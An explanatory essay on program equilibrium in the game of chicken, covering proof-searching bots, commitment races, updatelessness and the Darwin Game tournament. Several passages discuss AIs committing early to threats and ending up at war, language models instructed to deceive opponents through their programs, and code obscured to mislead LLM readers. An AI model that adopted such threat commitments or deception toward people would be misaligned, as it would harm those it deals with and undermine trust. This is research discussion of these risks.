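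This is an equilibrium for any q of at least 0.9. A designer would gain by daring slightly more often if the opponent didn't react, but a program that swerves with probability below q can't pass the test, so its opponent dares every time.

### A machine-checked answer

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, including how the prisoner's dilemma counterparts of C and D would play against each other. They conjectured that C's counterpart, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), would defect and D's counterpart, CUPOD, would cooperate.

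Critch and colleagues noted a gap in the argument that DUPOC defects and the other program cooperates. The argument starts from the programs' apparent symmetry, which suggests that they should make opposite moves. DUPOC would then have to be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. But exchanging the two moves in the programs' code doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker, so one program might have shorter proofs available than the other.

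Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap in November 2026 by specifying a theory that treats the two moves alike, representing them by 0 and 1 without fixing which is which. Exchanging the moves throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image with the same limit therefore always make opposite moves, so the conjecture is true for every limit.

Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. About 96,000 of these lines prove that the theory can verify its own proofs with a manageable amount of work. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, which is enough for the limited version of Löb's theorem.

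A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues corrected this by proving that it defects against every program if the limit on its proof search is large enough. If DIMCID finds a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", it defects, and the statement is then true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. Löb's theorem therefore guarantees that such a proof exists.

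### What carries over to chicken

These results apply to chicken because the programs never refer to payoffs. When swerving replaces cooperating and daring replaces defecting, program C dares and program D swerves at every limit, so C's designer gets +1 and D's gets -1. DIMCID seems to consider its opponent's response but always dares.

A and B are mirror images too, so if they have the same search limit, exactly one of them dares. With a very small limit, both play their defaults and B wins. With a large enough limit, the Löb argument applies and A wins. A designer choosing between them therefore needs to know the limit.

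Other matches are harder to settle because a theory can prove that a limited search fails. The search covers only finitely many texts, so a long enough proof could rule them out one by one. The outcome depends on whether some proof of the failure is short enough for the other program to find.

Sometimes no proof of what the opponent will do is short enough to find. Program B swerves if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent dares, and otherwise it dares. When two copies of B play each other, both dare, but no proof of this can fit within k characters. If one did, both copies would find it and swerve, and the proof would be wrong. Duclaux and colleagues use essentially this example to show that a program can't always prove, within its own limit, that a search with the same limit fails.

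In other cases the answer is unknown. A short proof that a search fails would give a proof, about k characters long, that the theory has no contradiction shorter than about k characters. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák found a lower bound on the length of such proofs, but it is not high enough to rule out one this short. Nine of the 78 pairings that Duclaux and colleagues examined depend on whether such a short proof exists.

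Four of the ten matches in chicken also depend on it. The table assumes that both programs have the same limit and that two programs of the same type are exact copies.

| Match | Result with a limited search |
|---|---|
| A and A | both swerve |
| B and B | both dare |
| C and D | C dares, D swerves |
| A and B | A dares and B swerves if the limit is large |
| C and C | both swerve if the limit is large |
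| D and D | both dare if the limit is large |
| C and A | A swerves; C dares unless it can prove that A's search fails |
| C and B | C dares; B dares unless it can prove that C's search fails |
| D and A | D swerves; A swerves unless it can prove that D's search fails |
| D and B | B dares; D swerves unless it can prove that B's search fails |

In the last four matches, soundness determines one program's move. For example, A dares against C only if it has proved that C swerves, and C swerves only if it has proved that A swerves. If A dared, C would therefore have proved something false, which soundness rules out, so A must swerve. C then dares by default unless there is a short proof that A swerves, in which case C finds it and swerves too.

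Two Cs with large limits remain in equilibrium, since C still never swerves against a program that dares.

Unequal limits have much the same effect as theories of different strength. If one A has an exponentially larger limit than the other, it can prove that the other's search fails by checking every text the other could have considered, so it dares. If one B has the same advantage over another B, it proves that the other will dare, so it swerves.

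## Whether any program can guarantee not yielding

Matcher C never swerves against a program that dares, so it crashes into DareBot. A designer would prefer a program that never yields to a darer and never crashes, but no such program exists.

### Three guarantees

A designer might want any of these guarantees, whatever the other designer submits:

| Guarantee | A program that provides it | Worst payoff |
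|---|---|---|
| It never swerves | DareBot | -10 |
| It never crashes | SwerveBot | -1 |
| It never swerves alone and never crashes | none | would be 0 |

To see why the last guarantee is impossible, take any program X and let it play DareBot:

1. DareBot dares, whatever X's code says.
2. If X swerves, it swerves alone.
3. If X dares, the two programs crash.

X can only swerve or dare. If it randomises, it swerves alone in some games and crashes in the rest. Better prediction doesn't help, since X's prediction that DareBot will dare may already be certain.

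Banning DareBot wouldn't help either. CliqueBot dares against every program whose text differs from its own, so X would have the same problem with a CliqueBot. The rules would have to exclude every program that dares against X.

No program can get more than -1 against DareBot, so -1 is the most that any program can guarantee. SwerveBot guarantees it by always swerving. Responder A dares only if it has proved that its opponent swerves, so if its theory is sound, it never crashes and also guarantees -1. It still gets +1 against SwerveBot.

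CliqueBot and C never swerve alone, but like DareBot they risk -10.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can avoid being exploited without reducing its payoff. Unexploitable programs such as CliqueBot never cooperate with a defector. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot and PrudentBot are also unexploitable, because they cooperate only after proving that the opponent will cooperate.

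In the version of the game that Oesterheld uses, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. An unexploitable program never gets 0, so it always gets at least 1. No program can guarantee more, because it gets at most 1 against an opponent that always defects. FairBot therefore guarantees as much as any program can, and it also cooperates with a copy of itself.

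| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for giving way to an aggressor (S) | 0 | -1 |
| Payoff for retaliating (P) | 1 | -10 |
| Most that a program can guarantee | 1, by defecting | -1, by swerving |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting both punishes the opponent and protects the program's own designer. In chicken, no single move does both, because daring punishes the opponent while swerving protects the designer. Against an opponent that dares, a program that refuses to yield scores S - P = 9 points fewer than one that swerves.

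Punishment also affects the other designer differently in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program that differs from CliqueBot gets at most the larger of S and P against it. The larger payoff is P in the prisoner's dilemma, where the other program gets it by defecting too, and S in chicken, where the other program gets it by giving way.

### Daring one time in eleven

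A program doesn't have to dare every time to make daring unprofitable for its opponent. If it dares against DareBot with probability d, DareBot's designer expects (1 - d)T + dP = 1 - 11d. This is no better than R, the payoff from mutual swerving, if

d ≥ (T - R) / (T - P) = 1/11, or about 9.1%.

At exactly 1/11, DareBot's designer expects 0. The punishing program's designer expects

(10/11) × (-1) + (1/11) × (-10) = -20/11,

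or about -1.82, instead of the -10 from a certain crash.

With a crash payoff of -100, the threshold would fall to 1/101 and the punisher would expect -1.98. A worse crash is a stronger deterrent, so the program can risk it less often. However bad the crash is, the punisher's expected payoff at the threshold stays above -2.

CliqueBot can use this milder punishment:

```
SoftCliqueBot(their_code):
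    if their_code = my_code:   output swerve
    otherwise:                 dare with probability 1/11
```

Two SoftCliqueBots both swerve, for 0 each. If one designer switches to a program that dares with probability x, that designer expects

x - 1/11 - 10x/11 = (x - 1)/11.

This is never above 0, so two SoftCliqueBots are in equilibrium. The table compares the two versions:

| Opponent | Payoff to CliqueBot's designer | Payoff to SoftCliqueBot's designer |
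|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | 0 | 0 |
| A copy with an extra space | -10 | -0.08 |
| SwerveBot | +1 | +0.09 |
| DareBot | -10 | -1.82 |

The extra space now costs almost nothing, because the two mismatched programs crash only once in 121 games.

If the punisher dares with probability 1/11, a designer loses nothing by switching to DareBot. Raising the probability to 1/10 makes the switch a loss. Daring 10% of the time is also the mixed equilibrium of ordinary chicken, in which every reply earns the same, so any program other than an exact copy would get -0.1. The punisher would then expect -1.9 against DareBot.

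The random choice has to be unpredictable to the opponent. If SoftCliqueBot calculated it from a number written in its source code, another program could do the same calculation, then dare when SoftCliqueBot was going to swerve and swerve when SoftCliqueBot was going to dare. That program's designer would get an average payoff of 10/11 - 1/11, or about 0.82.

SoftCliqueBot provides none of the three guarantees. If the other designer submits DareBot anyway, SoftCliqueBot swerves alone in ten games out of eleven and crashes in the other, so its expected payoff is worse than the -1 that SwerveBot guarantees. The punishment can only influence a designer who considers it before choosing a program.

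### Unfair offers

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposes a similar rule for bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Making a low offer is like daring in chicken, accepting it is like swerving, and rejecting it is like crashing.

Suppose the responder considers $5 fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability slightly below 5/(10 - q). The responder therefore accepts $4 about 83% of the time. The proposer keeps $6 when this happens but averages slightly less than $5, so gains nothing from the low offer.

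In the ultimatum game, a responder who always accepted low offers would encourage proposers to make them, but one who always rejected them would leave both players with nothing if one thought $5 was fair and the other thought $4.99 was. CliqueBot has the same problem because it always punishes a program whose source code differs from its own, even if the two are copies that differ only by a space.

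Yudkowsky also applies the rule to demands. A player facing a robot programmed to reject anything below $9 should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. If players always gave in to such a robot, others could turn themselves into one, and the "program equilibrium would be unstable". He presents the rule as an informal suggestion and says nobody has derived a solution from first principles.

He had described an earlier version in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In that version, a player accepts an unfair bargain only if the other player also does worse than in a fair one. In his example, two players could get 12 each by cooperating throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma, or 8 each by always defecting. A player should refuse a bargain that gives them 9 and the other player 14, but can accept one that gives them 10 and the other player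 11.

One commenter suggested that the other player should do strictly worse because an opponent who gets the same payoff either way might choose whatever hurts the first player most. In chicken, a designer who is indifferent between DareBot and SoftCliqueBot could do the same, which is a reason to dare slightly more than 1/11 of the time.

Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, applies the later rule to chicken. In his example, a darer gets 5 if the other player swerves and loses 100 in a crash. He takes 2 as the fair payoff, which the players can get by tossing a coin to decide who dares. Against a player committed to daring, he would swerve 97% of the time. The darer's expected payoff is then 0.97 × 5 - 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than the fair payoff of 2.

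### Objections to the rule

The main objection is that the other player may not respond to the rule at all. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a player who follows the rule refuses to let the other player's demands determine what counts as fair. The other player may refuse to let the first player's demands determine this, for the same reason. If they expect most people to give in to a firm demand, they may commit to one without considering who will punish it.

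A similar problem arises in chicken if some programs always swerve. Suppose they make up a fraction w of the opponents, and the rest dare against DareBot with probability d. DareBot's designer then expects

w + (1 - w)(1 - 11d) = 1 - 11d(1 - w).

If a share w of opponents always swerve and the others dare with probability d, DareBot's expected payoff is at or below 0 only when d is at least 1/(11(1 - w)). If half of the opponents always swerve, the others have to dare at least 2/11 of the time. If more than 10/11 always swerve, DareBot's expected payoff is positive even if all the others dare every time.

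Yudkowsky considers the same effect when he compares his rule with how people behave. In the experiments he cites, responders accepted 45% of $3 offers, although accepting 71% would still have made such offers unprofitable. He suggests that harsher punishment may make sense when some other responders are too lenient. If most responders accepted $3 offers 70% of the time but more than one in 14 accepted them 90% of the time, a proposer would still gain by making them.

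A commenter on Samin's post argued that the target of a threat and the player making it face the same choice. The target benefits from a fixed policy of resisting if the other player responds to that policy, and the player making the threat benefits from a fixed policy of carrying it out. DiGiovanni argues that if both players protect their bargaining power by ignoring information about each other's demands, they are playing ordinary chicken again, where each dares if they expect the other to swerve.

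Fair demands are acceptable to more opponents, and he expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. But he objects to treating the rule as a complete solution, since this would require nearly everyone to follow it. Even agents with the same theory of rational choice might model the situation differently and disagree about what to do.

The equilibrium calculation doesn't settle this dispute, because it shows only that a designer can't gain by switching to DareBot against a known SoftCliqueBot. Each designer submits a program without knowing the other's, so a designer who expects SwerveBot still has a reason to choose DareBot.

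Another commenter asked how the rule applies to a boulder rolling towards a car. Any sensible driver would swerve, which seems to give other players a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that the driver should swerve for natural boulders but not for those created to make drivers swerve. Yudkowsky makes the same exception for nature, since nobody should refuse to harvest a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

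In the program game, a designer's motive may not be apparent from the code. DareBot's text is the same whether its designer hoped to exploit an opponent or submitted the shortest program that came to mind.

### Programs that nobody can read

SoftCliqueBot only checks whether the opponent's source code matches its own, so it works equally well against obscure code. Responders and matchers have to predict the opponent's move, and no method can do this for every program.

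This follows from Rice's theorem in computability theory. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how its text is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no general method can decide which programs have it. Daring against a particular opponent is such a property.

`predict` cannot always be right, for much the same reason as in Rubinstein's argument about programs that never stop. An opponent could run `predict` on its own text and then make the opposite move. If `predict` answered "swerve", both the opponent and the responder would dare, and they would crash. If it answers "unknown", the designer can at least choose the responder's move.

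The theorem allows some programs to be easy to read, as DareBot is. Most designers who want an opponent to understand their program can write it clearly, but a designer can also make a program deliberately obscure.

*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives an example in which a tool renamed the variables in a short Java program, added code that had no effect and reordered the program's steps, all without changing the output. A language model reading the original had recognised the formula from the descriptive name `binomialCoefficient` and used it to work out the answer, a shortcut that renaming removes.

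Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested a milder form of obscurity by replacing every name in their prisoner's dilemma programs with a meaningless string. o4-mini's accuracy fell only from 88% to 84%. Across the models they tested, programs that used randomness were harder to classify than those that didn't.

If half of the opponents dare and a responder identifies each kind correctly 84% of the time, 16% of the opponents it expects to swerve will dare. This is above the 10% limit for daring, so the responder should swerve whatever it predicts.

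Readable code can also be misleading or complicated. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told language models to use deception where it helped, some of the models' programs seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. These models did not score much better than their opponents. In the coin-collecting game, programs also grew more complex over most of the ten rounds, as the models dealt with a harder task. A reader therefore can't assume that complicated code contains a hidden instruction to dare.

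### Programs that use up the reader's time

Code can be perfectly clear and still take too long to predict. Here is an example:

```
SlowBot(their_code):
    start with the number 48213
    hash it ten million times
    if the result is odd:   output dare
    otherwise:              output swerve
```

SlowBot's designer can run the calculation beforehand and choose a starting number that makes SlowBot dare. To predict that move, the opponent has to repeat the calculation unless it finds a shortcut. If both programs have the same time limit and SlowBot uses nearly all of it, the opponent can't repeat the calculation and still output a move in time.

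A delay alone is less effective. If SlowBot did the same calculation and then dared regardless of the result, a program that searches for proofs would only have to prove that the calculation ends and that SlowBot dares afterwards.

The rules can create another kind of hidden darer. Oesterheld mentions the option of treating a program that never stops as a defector. If the rules of chicken treated such a program as a darer, a designer could submit an endless calculation instead of DareBot, and an opponent that simulated it would never see it move.

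### What each default costs

When a program can't predict its opponent, it has to use its default move. The table shows the expected payoffs for three possible defaults:

| Default | Payoff if the opponent dares | Payoff if the opponent swerves | What the opponent's designer gets by daring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | -1 | 0 | +1 |
| Dare | -10 | +1 | -10 |
| Dare with probability 1/11 | -1.82 | +0.09 | 0 |

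A program that can't predict its opponent risks less by swerving than by daring, since swerving gives up 1 point against a swerver, while daring loses 9 points against a darer. But swerving by default can reward opponents for being hard to predict. DareBot gets -10 against D, which matches its opponent's move, while a SlowBot that D can't predict gets +1 because D swerves.

Daring by default removes this reward, but it also punishes harmless programs that are too complicated to read. For example, two copies of C crash when their search limit is too small.

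If C instead dares with probability 1/11 when it finds no proof, two copies that run out of time lose only 0.08 each on average. With enough time they still both swerve, because the argument from Löb's theorem depends only on what C does after finding a proof. A hidden darer gets 0 on average against this version of C, which is no more than a program gets when C can prove it will swerve. C's designer still loses 1.82 on average against the hidden darer.

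## Choosing which program to submit

A program can read its opponent's code before it moves, but its designer has to choose the program without knowing what the other designer will submit. A designer might submit DareBot because a responder will read it and swerve. If both designers reason this way, their two DareBots crash, even though each receives the other's code. Choosing a program can therefore be a game of chicken too.

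### Populations of DareBots and responders

Suppose designers can submit only DareBot or responder A, which searches for proofs and swerves against a copy of itself. The row designer's payoff comes first.

| | Responder | DareBot |
|---|---|---|
| Responder | 0, 0 | -1, +1 |
| DareBot | +1, -1 | -10, -10 |

This is the original chicken table with programs in place of moves, so a designer should submit DareBot only if the chance of meeting another DareBot is below 10%.

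Biologists use such tables to work out which mix of behaviours a population will settle into. In a common model called replicator dynamics, individuals meet at random, and types that score above the average become more common. If a share x of the programs are DareBots, the average payoffs are:

- DareBot: (1 - x) - 10x = 1 - 11x
- Responder: -x

These payoffs are equal when x = 0.1. DareBots do better than responders and spread when their share is below this, and decline when it is above, so the population settles at 10% DareBots. The average payoff is then -0.1, the same as for ordinary players who know nothing about each other and randomise.

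Responders that simulate each other do worse, because they crash one time in four and get -2.5 each. The payoffs are then:

- DareBot: 1 - 11x
- Responder: -x - 2.5(1 - x) = 1.5x - 2.5

These are equal when 12.5x = 3.5, so the share of DareBots rises to 28%. DareBots score no more against responders than before, but responders score less against each other. About 21% of all matches now end in a crash, and the average payoff is -2.08.

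This population is stable only if nobody submits SwerveBot, which gets -1 against both of the other programs. SwerveBots would therefore spread, and responders would start to profit from them. With shares d of DareBots, r of responders and s of SwerveBots, the payoffs are:

- DareBot: 1 - 11d
- Responder: -d - 2.5r + s
- SwerveBot: -d - r

All three types of program earn the same average payoff, -0.48, when about 13% of the programs are DareBots, 35% are responders and 52% are SwerveBots. This population does much better than the one without SwerveBots, and more than half of its programs don't read code.

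### Matchers and the programs they protect

Matchers that swerve against each other, such as copies of C, drive out DareBots even when DareBots start as the majority. A DareBot crashes into every opponent and gets -10. A matcher crashes only into DareBots, so it gets -10x on average, where x is the share of DareBots in the population. The matcher therefore does better in any mix of the two.

SwerveBots are harder to keep out because a SwerveBot among matchers gets 0, the same as a matcher, so SwerveBots can become more common by chance. Once they make up more than 10/11 of the population (about 91%), enough opponents swerve for a newly arrived DareBot to profit.

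SwerveBots can become common enough for DareBots to invade without relying on chance, because matchers lose more than SwerveBots do against a DareBot. In a population of 50% matchers, 49% SwerveBots and 1% DareBots, the DareBots get -4.61 on average and soon disappear. The matchers get -0.10 and the SwerveBots -0.01, so the SwerveBots gain on the matchers. If DareBots keep arriving, each failed invasion increases the share of SwerveBots relative to matchers, until an invasion succeeds.

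The matchers then die out, leaving 10% DareBots and 90% SwerveBots. A matcher entering this population would get -1, well below the average of -0.1, so matchers can't come back one at a time.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes the same weakness in a different game. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally with a recipient or keeps it all. Each player writes a strategy in ordinary language, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's text. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy implies.

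In a tournament of nine strategies, the highest scorer shared only with strategies that would share with it. The unconditional sharer came eighth and the unconditional taker last. But if there are no takers, unconditional sharers earn as much as conditional ones, and each additional unconditional sharer makes taking more profitable.

Glass considers two remedies. A "cooperation coalition" shares only with cooperators that don't share unconditionally, which penalizes unconditional sharing. A strategy called "chivalry" treats each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional sharer, which penalizes exploiting unconditional sharers. The two remedies conflict because each penalizes behavior that the other requires, and they took from each other in the tournament.

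PrudentBot, which dares against SwerveBot but swerves against matchers and its own copies, resembles the coalition. Suppose a population consists of PrudentBots, SwerveBots and DareBots, with shares p, s and d. A PrudentBot gets s - 10d and a SwerveBot gets -p - d, so the difference is

s + p - 9d = 1 - 10d.

PrudentBots therefore do better than SwerveBots whenever DareBots make up less than 10% of the population. They can also take over the population of 10% DareBots and 90% SwerveBots. The first few PrudentBots do as well as SwerveBots, but they crash into DareBots instead of yielding. This pushes the share of DareBots below 10%, after which PrudentBots do better than both other types.

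The conflict between the remedies does more harm in chicken than in the dictator game, where the recipient has no move and nobody can crash. A chivalrous program would dare against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot dares against SwerveBot. PrudentBot never swerves against a program that dares, so the two would crash and both designers would get -10.

### Commitment races

The incentive to submit DareBot is a simple case of a more general problem. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that some agents will rush to bind themselves before others do, and that the rush can end in disaster. His argument runs as follows:

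1. Some agents choose only by the expected consequences of their options. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrow sense: they don't care how the options came about, for example whether someone created them by making a threat.
2. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the other to give in and not retaliate.
3. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless doing so would invite too many further threats.
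4. Sometimes the stakes are so high, or reputation matters so little, that giving in is better anyway.
5. An agent that commits first can therefore control what later ones do. In chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.
6. Each agent thus has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has learned or thought much.
7. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may lock in an outcome that is terrible for all of them, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels.

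A responder behaves as steps 2 and 3 describe.

Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which an agent learns about the others, not to clock time. Each agent has its own order, and its choices at any point accommodate the commitments it has learned about by then. In the program game, the designers submit simultaneously and the programs run simultaneously, but DareBot still comes first because nothing it reads can affect its move. A responder comes later because it learns that DareBot will dare before it decides. DareBot would win even if its designer wrote it a year after the responder.

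In his example of a disaster, two AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up at war even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

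Kokotajlo answers several objections. One is that intelligent agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. He replies that the pressure to commit early makes them choose before they know enough to choose well. Another is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI could bind itself simply by changing its code, that others would find the commitment easier to believe, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against.

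A third objection is that an AI gullible enough to fall for this argument would fall for many other bad arguments for acting at once, and so would be harmless. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he is certain that the stakes justify more work on preventing them.

### Should the weaker reasoner win?

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Under his rule for unfair offers, an agent doesn't benefit from making an excessive demand, even if it makes the demand earlier.

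He started working on decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He recommended similar suspicion here. If an argument concludes that whoever commits first "logically" gets $9 and leaves the other with $1, something has probably gone wrong, especially if the winner has less computing power. DareBot's win over a responder is an example, since a one-line program beats one that can search through millions of proofs.

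Kokotajlo largely agreed. He answered that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle such situations well, which was why he had limited his argument to consequentialists. But he was less confident about the AIs that people will build. An expert asked today for a theory of rational choice would probably recommend some form of best response, which is consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense. An AI might also pick up this way of thinking early in its development and be caught in a race before it could adopt a better one.

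Another participant, who had worked on the problem since 2009, doubted that a neat solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but nobody knew how to turn this into a general decision theory. Perhaps agents would try to win such races as cleverly as they could, or would mix racing with trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only described what a solution would have to look like.

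Kokotajlo added that the incentive to commit depends on whom an agent expects to meet. Exploiting others benefits an agent if most of them give in, but leads to damaging fights if many have defences. In chicken with the payoffs used here, committing to dare is worse than mutual swerving once more than one opponent in 11 resists.

That protection is fragile in the population of matchers. Whenever a matcher meets a DareBot, its designer gets 9 points less by resisting than by yielding, so designers who care only about their own payoff would rather leave the resisting to others.

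### Deciding before learning anything

Some researchers expected advanced AIs to avoid commitment races by being "updateless". An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before it receives any information, and keeps to it whatever it learns. Suppose someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $1,000, but only if it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, when an ordinary agent would keep its money.

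An updateless agent also wouldn't give in just because it had learned of a dare. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) uses the example of chicken to argue that this doesn't remove the race. A player who will be aggressive only if the other player isn't lets the other player decide the outcome, as a responder does. A player can avoid this by committing without looking, but the best commitment then depends on the player's initial beliefs about others, which may be wrong.

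Suppose each designer initially believes that the other will dare with probability 5%. With the payoffs used here, daring has an expected payoff of 1 - 11 × 0.05 = 0.45, compared with -0.05 for swerving. If both designers then commit to daring regardless of what their programs read, each gets -10, even though reading the other program would have revealed the danger.

Soto notes that even thinking about the game can be a kind of learning. A player who considers the other's incentives may conclude that the other will dare, and then feel pressure to swerve. This gives both players a reason to stop thinking and commit. He quotes the researcher Abram Demski, who described two such agents as in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

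Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on the information, the opponent can still influence it. If it doesn't, the agent commits without using what it has learned. Agents therefore have to trade off the benefits of learning against the benefits of being impossible to influence. He thinks most superintelligences are unlikely to settle on the same compromise or to avoid commitment races easily. Greater intelligence may not help enough, because their opponents would also be more intelligent and so harder to understand.

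One commenter proposed a way to learn safely, in which two programs playing chicken first try to agree on a lottery that picks one of them to dare. If a program finds that its opponent has committed to daring instead, it should dare often enough, rather than always swerve, that the opponent's designer would have done better to join the lottery. With the payoffs used here, that means daring slightly more than one time in 11, as with a slightly stricter SoftCliqueBot.

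The commenter argued that designers should choose a decision theory strategically, since a program that always yields to a dare gives its opponent a reason to dare. If the program sometimes dares back, so that both crash, the opponent's best reply is to cooperate. The commenter added that a program that reads that its opponent will dare may be running inside the opponent's simulation, where its willingness to crash could still prevent the dare.

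Soto shared the intuition but questioned the assumption that the other designer would accept the lottery. That designer might instead go further and punish anyone whose idea of a fair outcome differs too much from their own. So whether crashing on purpose makes sense depends on the designers' initial beliefs about each other. Soto accepted that many agents with realistic beliefs may be able to cooperate safely, but he saw no method that works for every set of beliefs.

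### The Darwin Game

A tournament on the forum LessWrong tested many of these approaches in a game similar to chicken. According to the rules in *The Darwin Game* (2020), pairs of programs, or bots, played at least 100 turns against each other. On each turn, both bots named a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each bot scored its own number. Otherwise, neither scored. Bots could read their opponent's source code.

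Each entry started with 100 copies in a common pool. After every round, the organiser gave each entry a share of the next pool equal to its share of all points. More than 50 bots took part, including simple ones the organiser added.

Most serious bots used only the numbers 2 and 3, which gives this table:

| | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot plays 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Bot plays 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

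Playing 3 is like daring and playing 2 is like swerving, which the participants called "folding". In chicken, a swerver does worse against a darer, but here a bot that folds gets 2 whatever its opponent does. Another difference is that a bot that met its own copy automatically got 2.5 points per turn, so aggressive bots never crashed into their own copies.

That bonus should have helped aggressive bots. If a share x of the pool always plays 3 and the rest always play 2, the aggressive bots average 3 - x/2 and the others average 2.5 - x/2, so the aggressive bots would take over completely. Without the bonus, they would settle at one third of the pool.

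In practice, the bots that always attacked were among the first to disappear:

| Bot | How it played | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Silly 5 Bot | always 5 | 5 |
| Silly 3 Bot | always 3 | 8 |
| AbstractSpyTreeBot | simulated opponents | 26 |
| Silly 2 Bot | always 2 | 28 |
| CloneBot | cooperated with a clique of similar bots | 44 |
| MeasureBot | sabotaged bots that simulated it | 436 |
| CooperateBot [Insub] | alternated or randomised, without reading code | 1,208 |
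| EarlyBirdMimicBot | simulated a few opponents and joined the clique by deception | won |

The attackers failed because few opponents folded, and most that did held out for ten or more turns of attack. Attacking the clique's bots earned less than cooperating with them would have. As one participant noted in the comments on the conclusion of *The Darwin Game*, a bot that attacks for dozens of turns to find out whether its opponent will fold ruins its own score in a pool where most opponents won't.

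The winning program, by a participant called Multicore, combined several methods. It could simulate every sequence of 2s and 3s over the next few turns and choose the best one. In early rounds, it folded after ten 3s in a row if it couldn't simulate the opponent, but it stopped folding in later rounds. Multicore saw that looking only a few turns ahead would make folding seem best against a bully that would have backed down if the bot had retaliated.

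Reading code mattered less to the victory than this design suggests. Multicore's EarlyBirdMimicBot simulated only very short, simple programs, because an opponent's code might damage any program that ran it. MeasureBot showed that this caution was justified. Only the PasswordBots were simple enough to simulate, and two people had submitted those at Multicore's request so that EarlyBirdMimicBot could exploit them. Multicore concluded afterwards that he hadn't needed simulation at all.

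Multicore's bot gained more from the clique, whose members shared most of their code and cooperated with any bot that had the same code. Each member could add their own instructions, which would take effect in round 90. Multicore spent more than eight hours looking for a way around the check for shared code. He found a character that the check treated as a line break but the programming language did not. He put it in a comment, so his bot passed the check even though the computer skipped most of the shared code. The other members' bots cooperated with his, while his own code exploited simple bots from the start. The rest of the clique died out before round 90.

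The runner-up didn't read code. It started with 2. If the two numbers on the last turn added up to 5, it played its opponent's last number, so that the bots took turns getting 3. Otherwise it chose at random between the higher number just played and 5 minus that number. This rule solves the problem of two responders that both dare or both swerve, but it needs many turns, and the program game has only one.

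A single tournament does not support firm conclusions. Bugs in the game engine spoiled two earlier runs, one of which the clique won. The third-placed participant thought the bonus for meeting copies was decisive, because once all the remaining bots cooperated with each other, the one with the most copies had an advantage that kept growing.

### Experiments with language models

In the experiments where language models revised their programs over ten rounds, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave copies of Kimi-K2 three goals. Some copies only had to maximise their payoff, some also had to avoid deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some had instructions to deceive when it helped. Each pairing played in ten separate runs.

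The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round, and much less after that. In later rounds, the models read the opponent's previous program themselves and built their response into their next program. A judge classed only about 10% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

In chicken, adjusting this way could go badly. Suppose two designers submit responders that swerve against each other. If each then chooses the best reply to the other's last program, both submit DareBot and crash. In the next round both return to a program that swerves, and the cycle repeats. They would average -5 per round, far worse than if neither had revised their program.

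Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics to see which goals would spread. In the coin-collecting game, models that only maximised their own payoff took over the whole population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could become entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive, depending on its initial mix. They did not test chicken, where retaliation hurts the retaliator much more.

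Duclaux and colleagues likewise used the prisoner's dilemma for their simulations of partial transparency. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain, and the more cooperation replicator dynamics selected. The same work also proves a theorem that applies to chicken. If each player can change what their program does without the other program noticing, equilibria without randomness have only the outcomes that such equilibria have in the original game. In chicken, one player then dares and the other swerves, so they can't both swerve.

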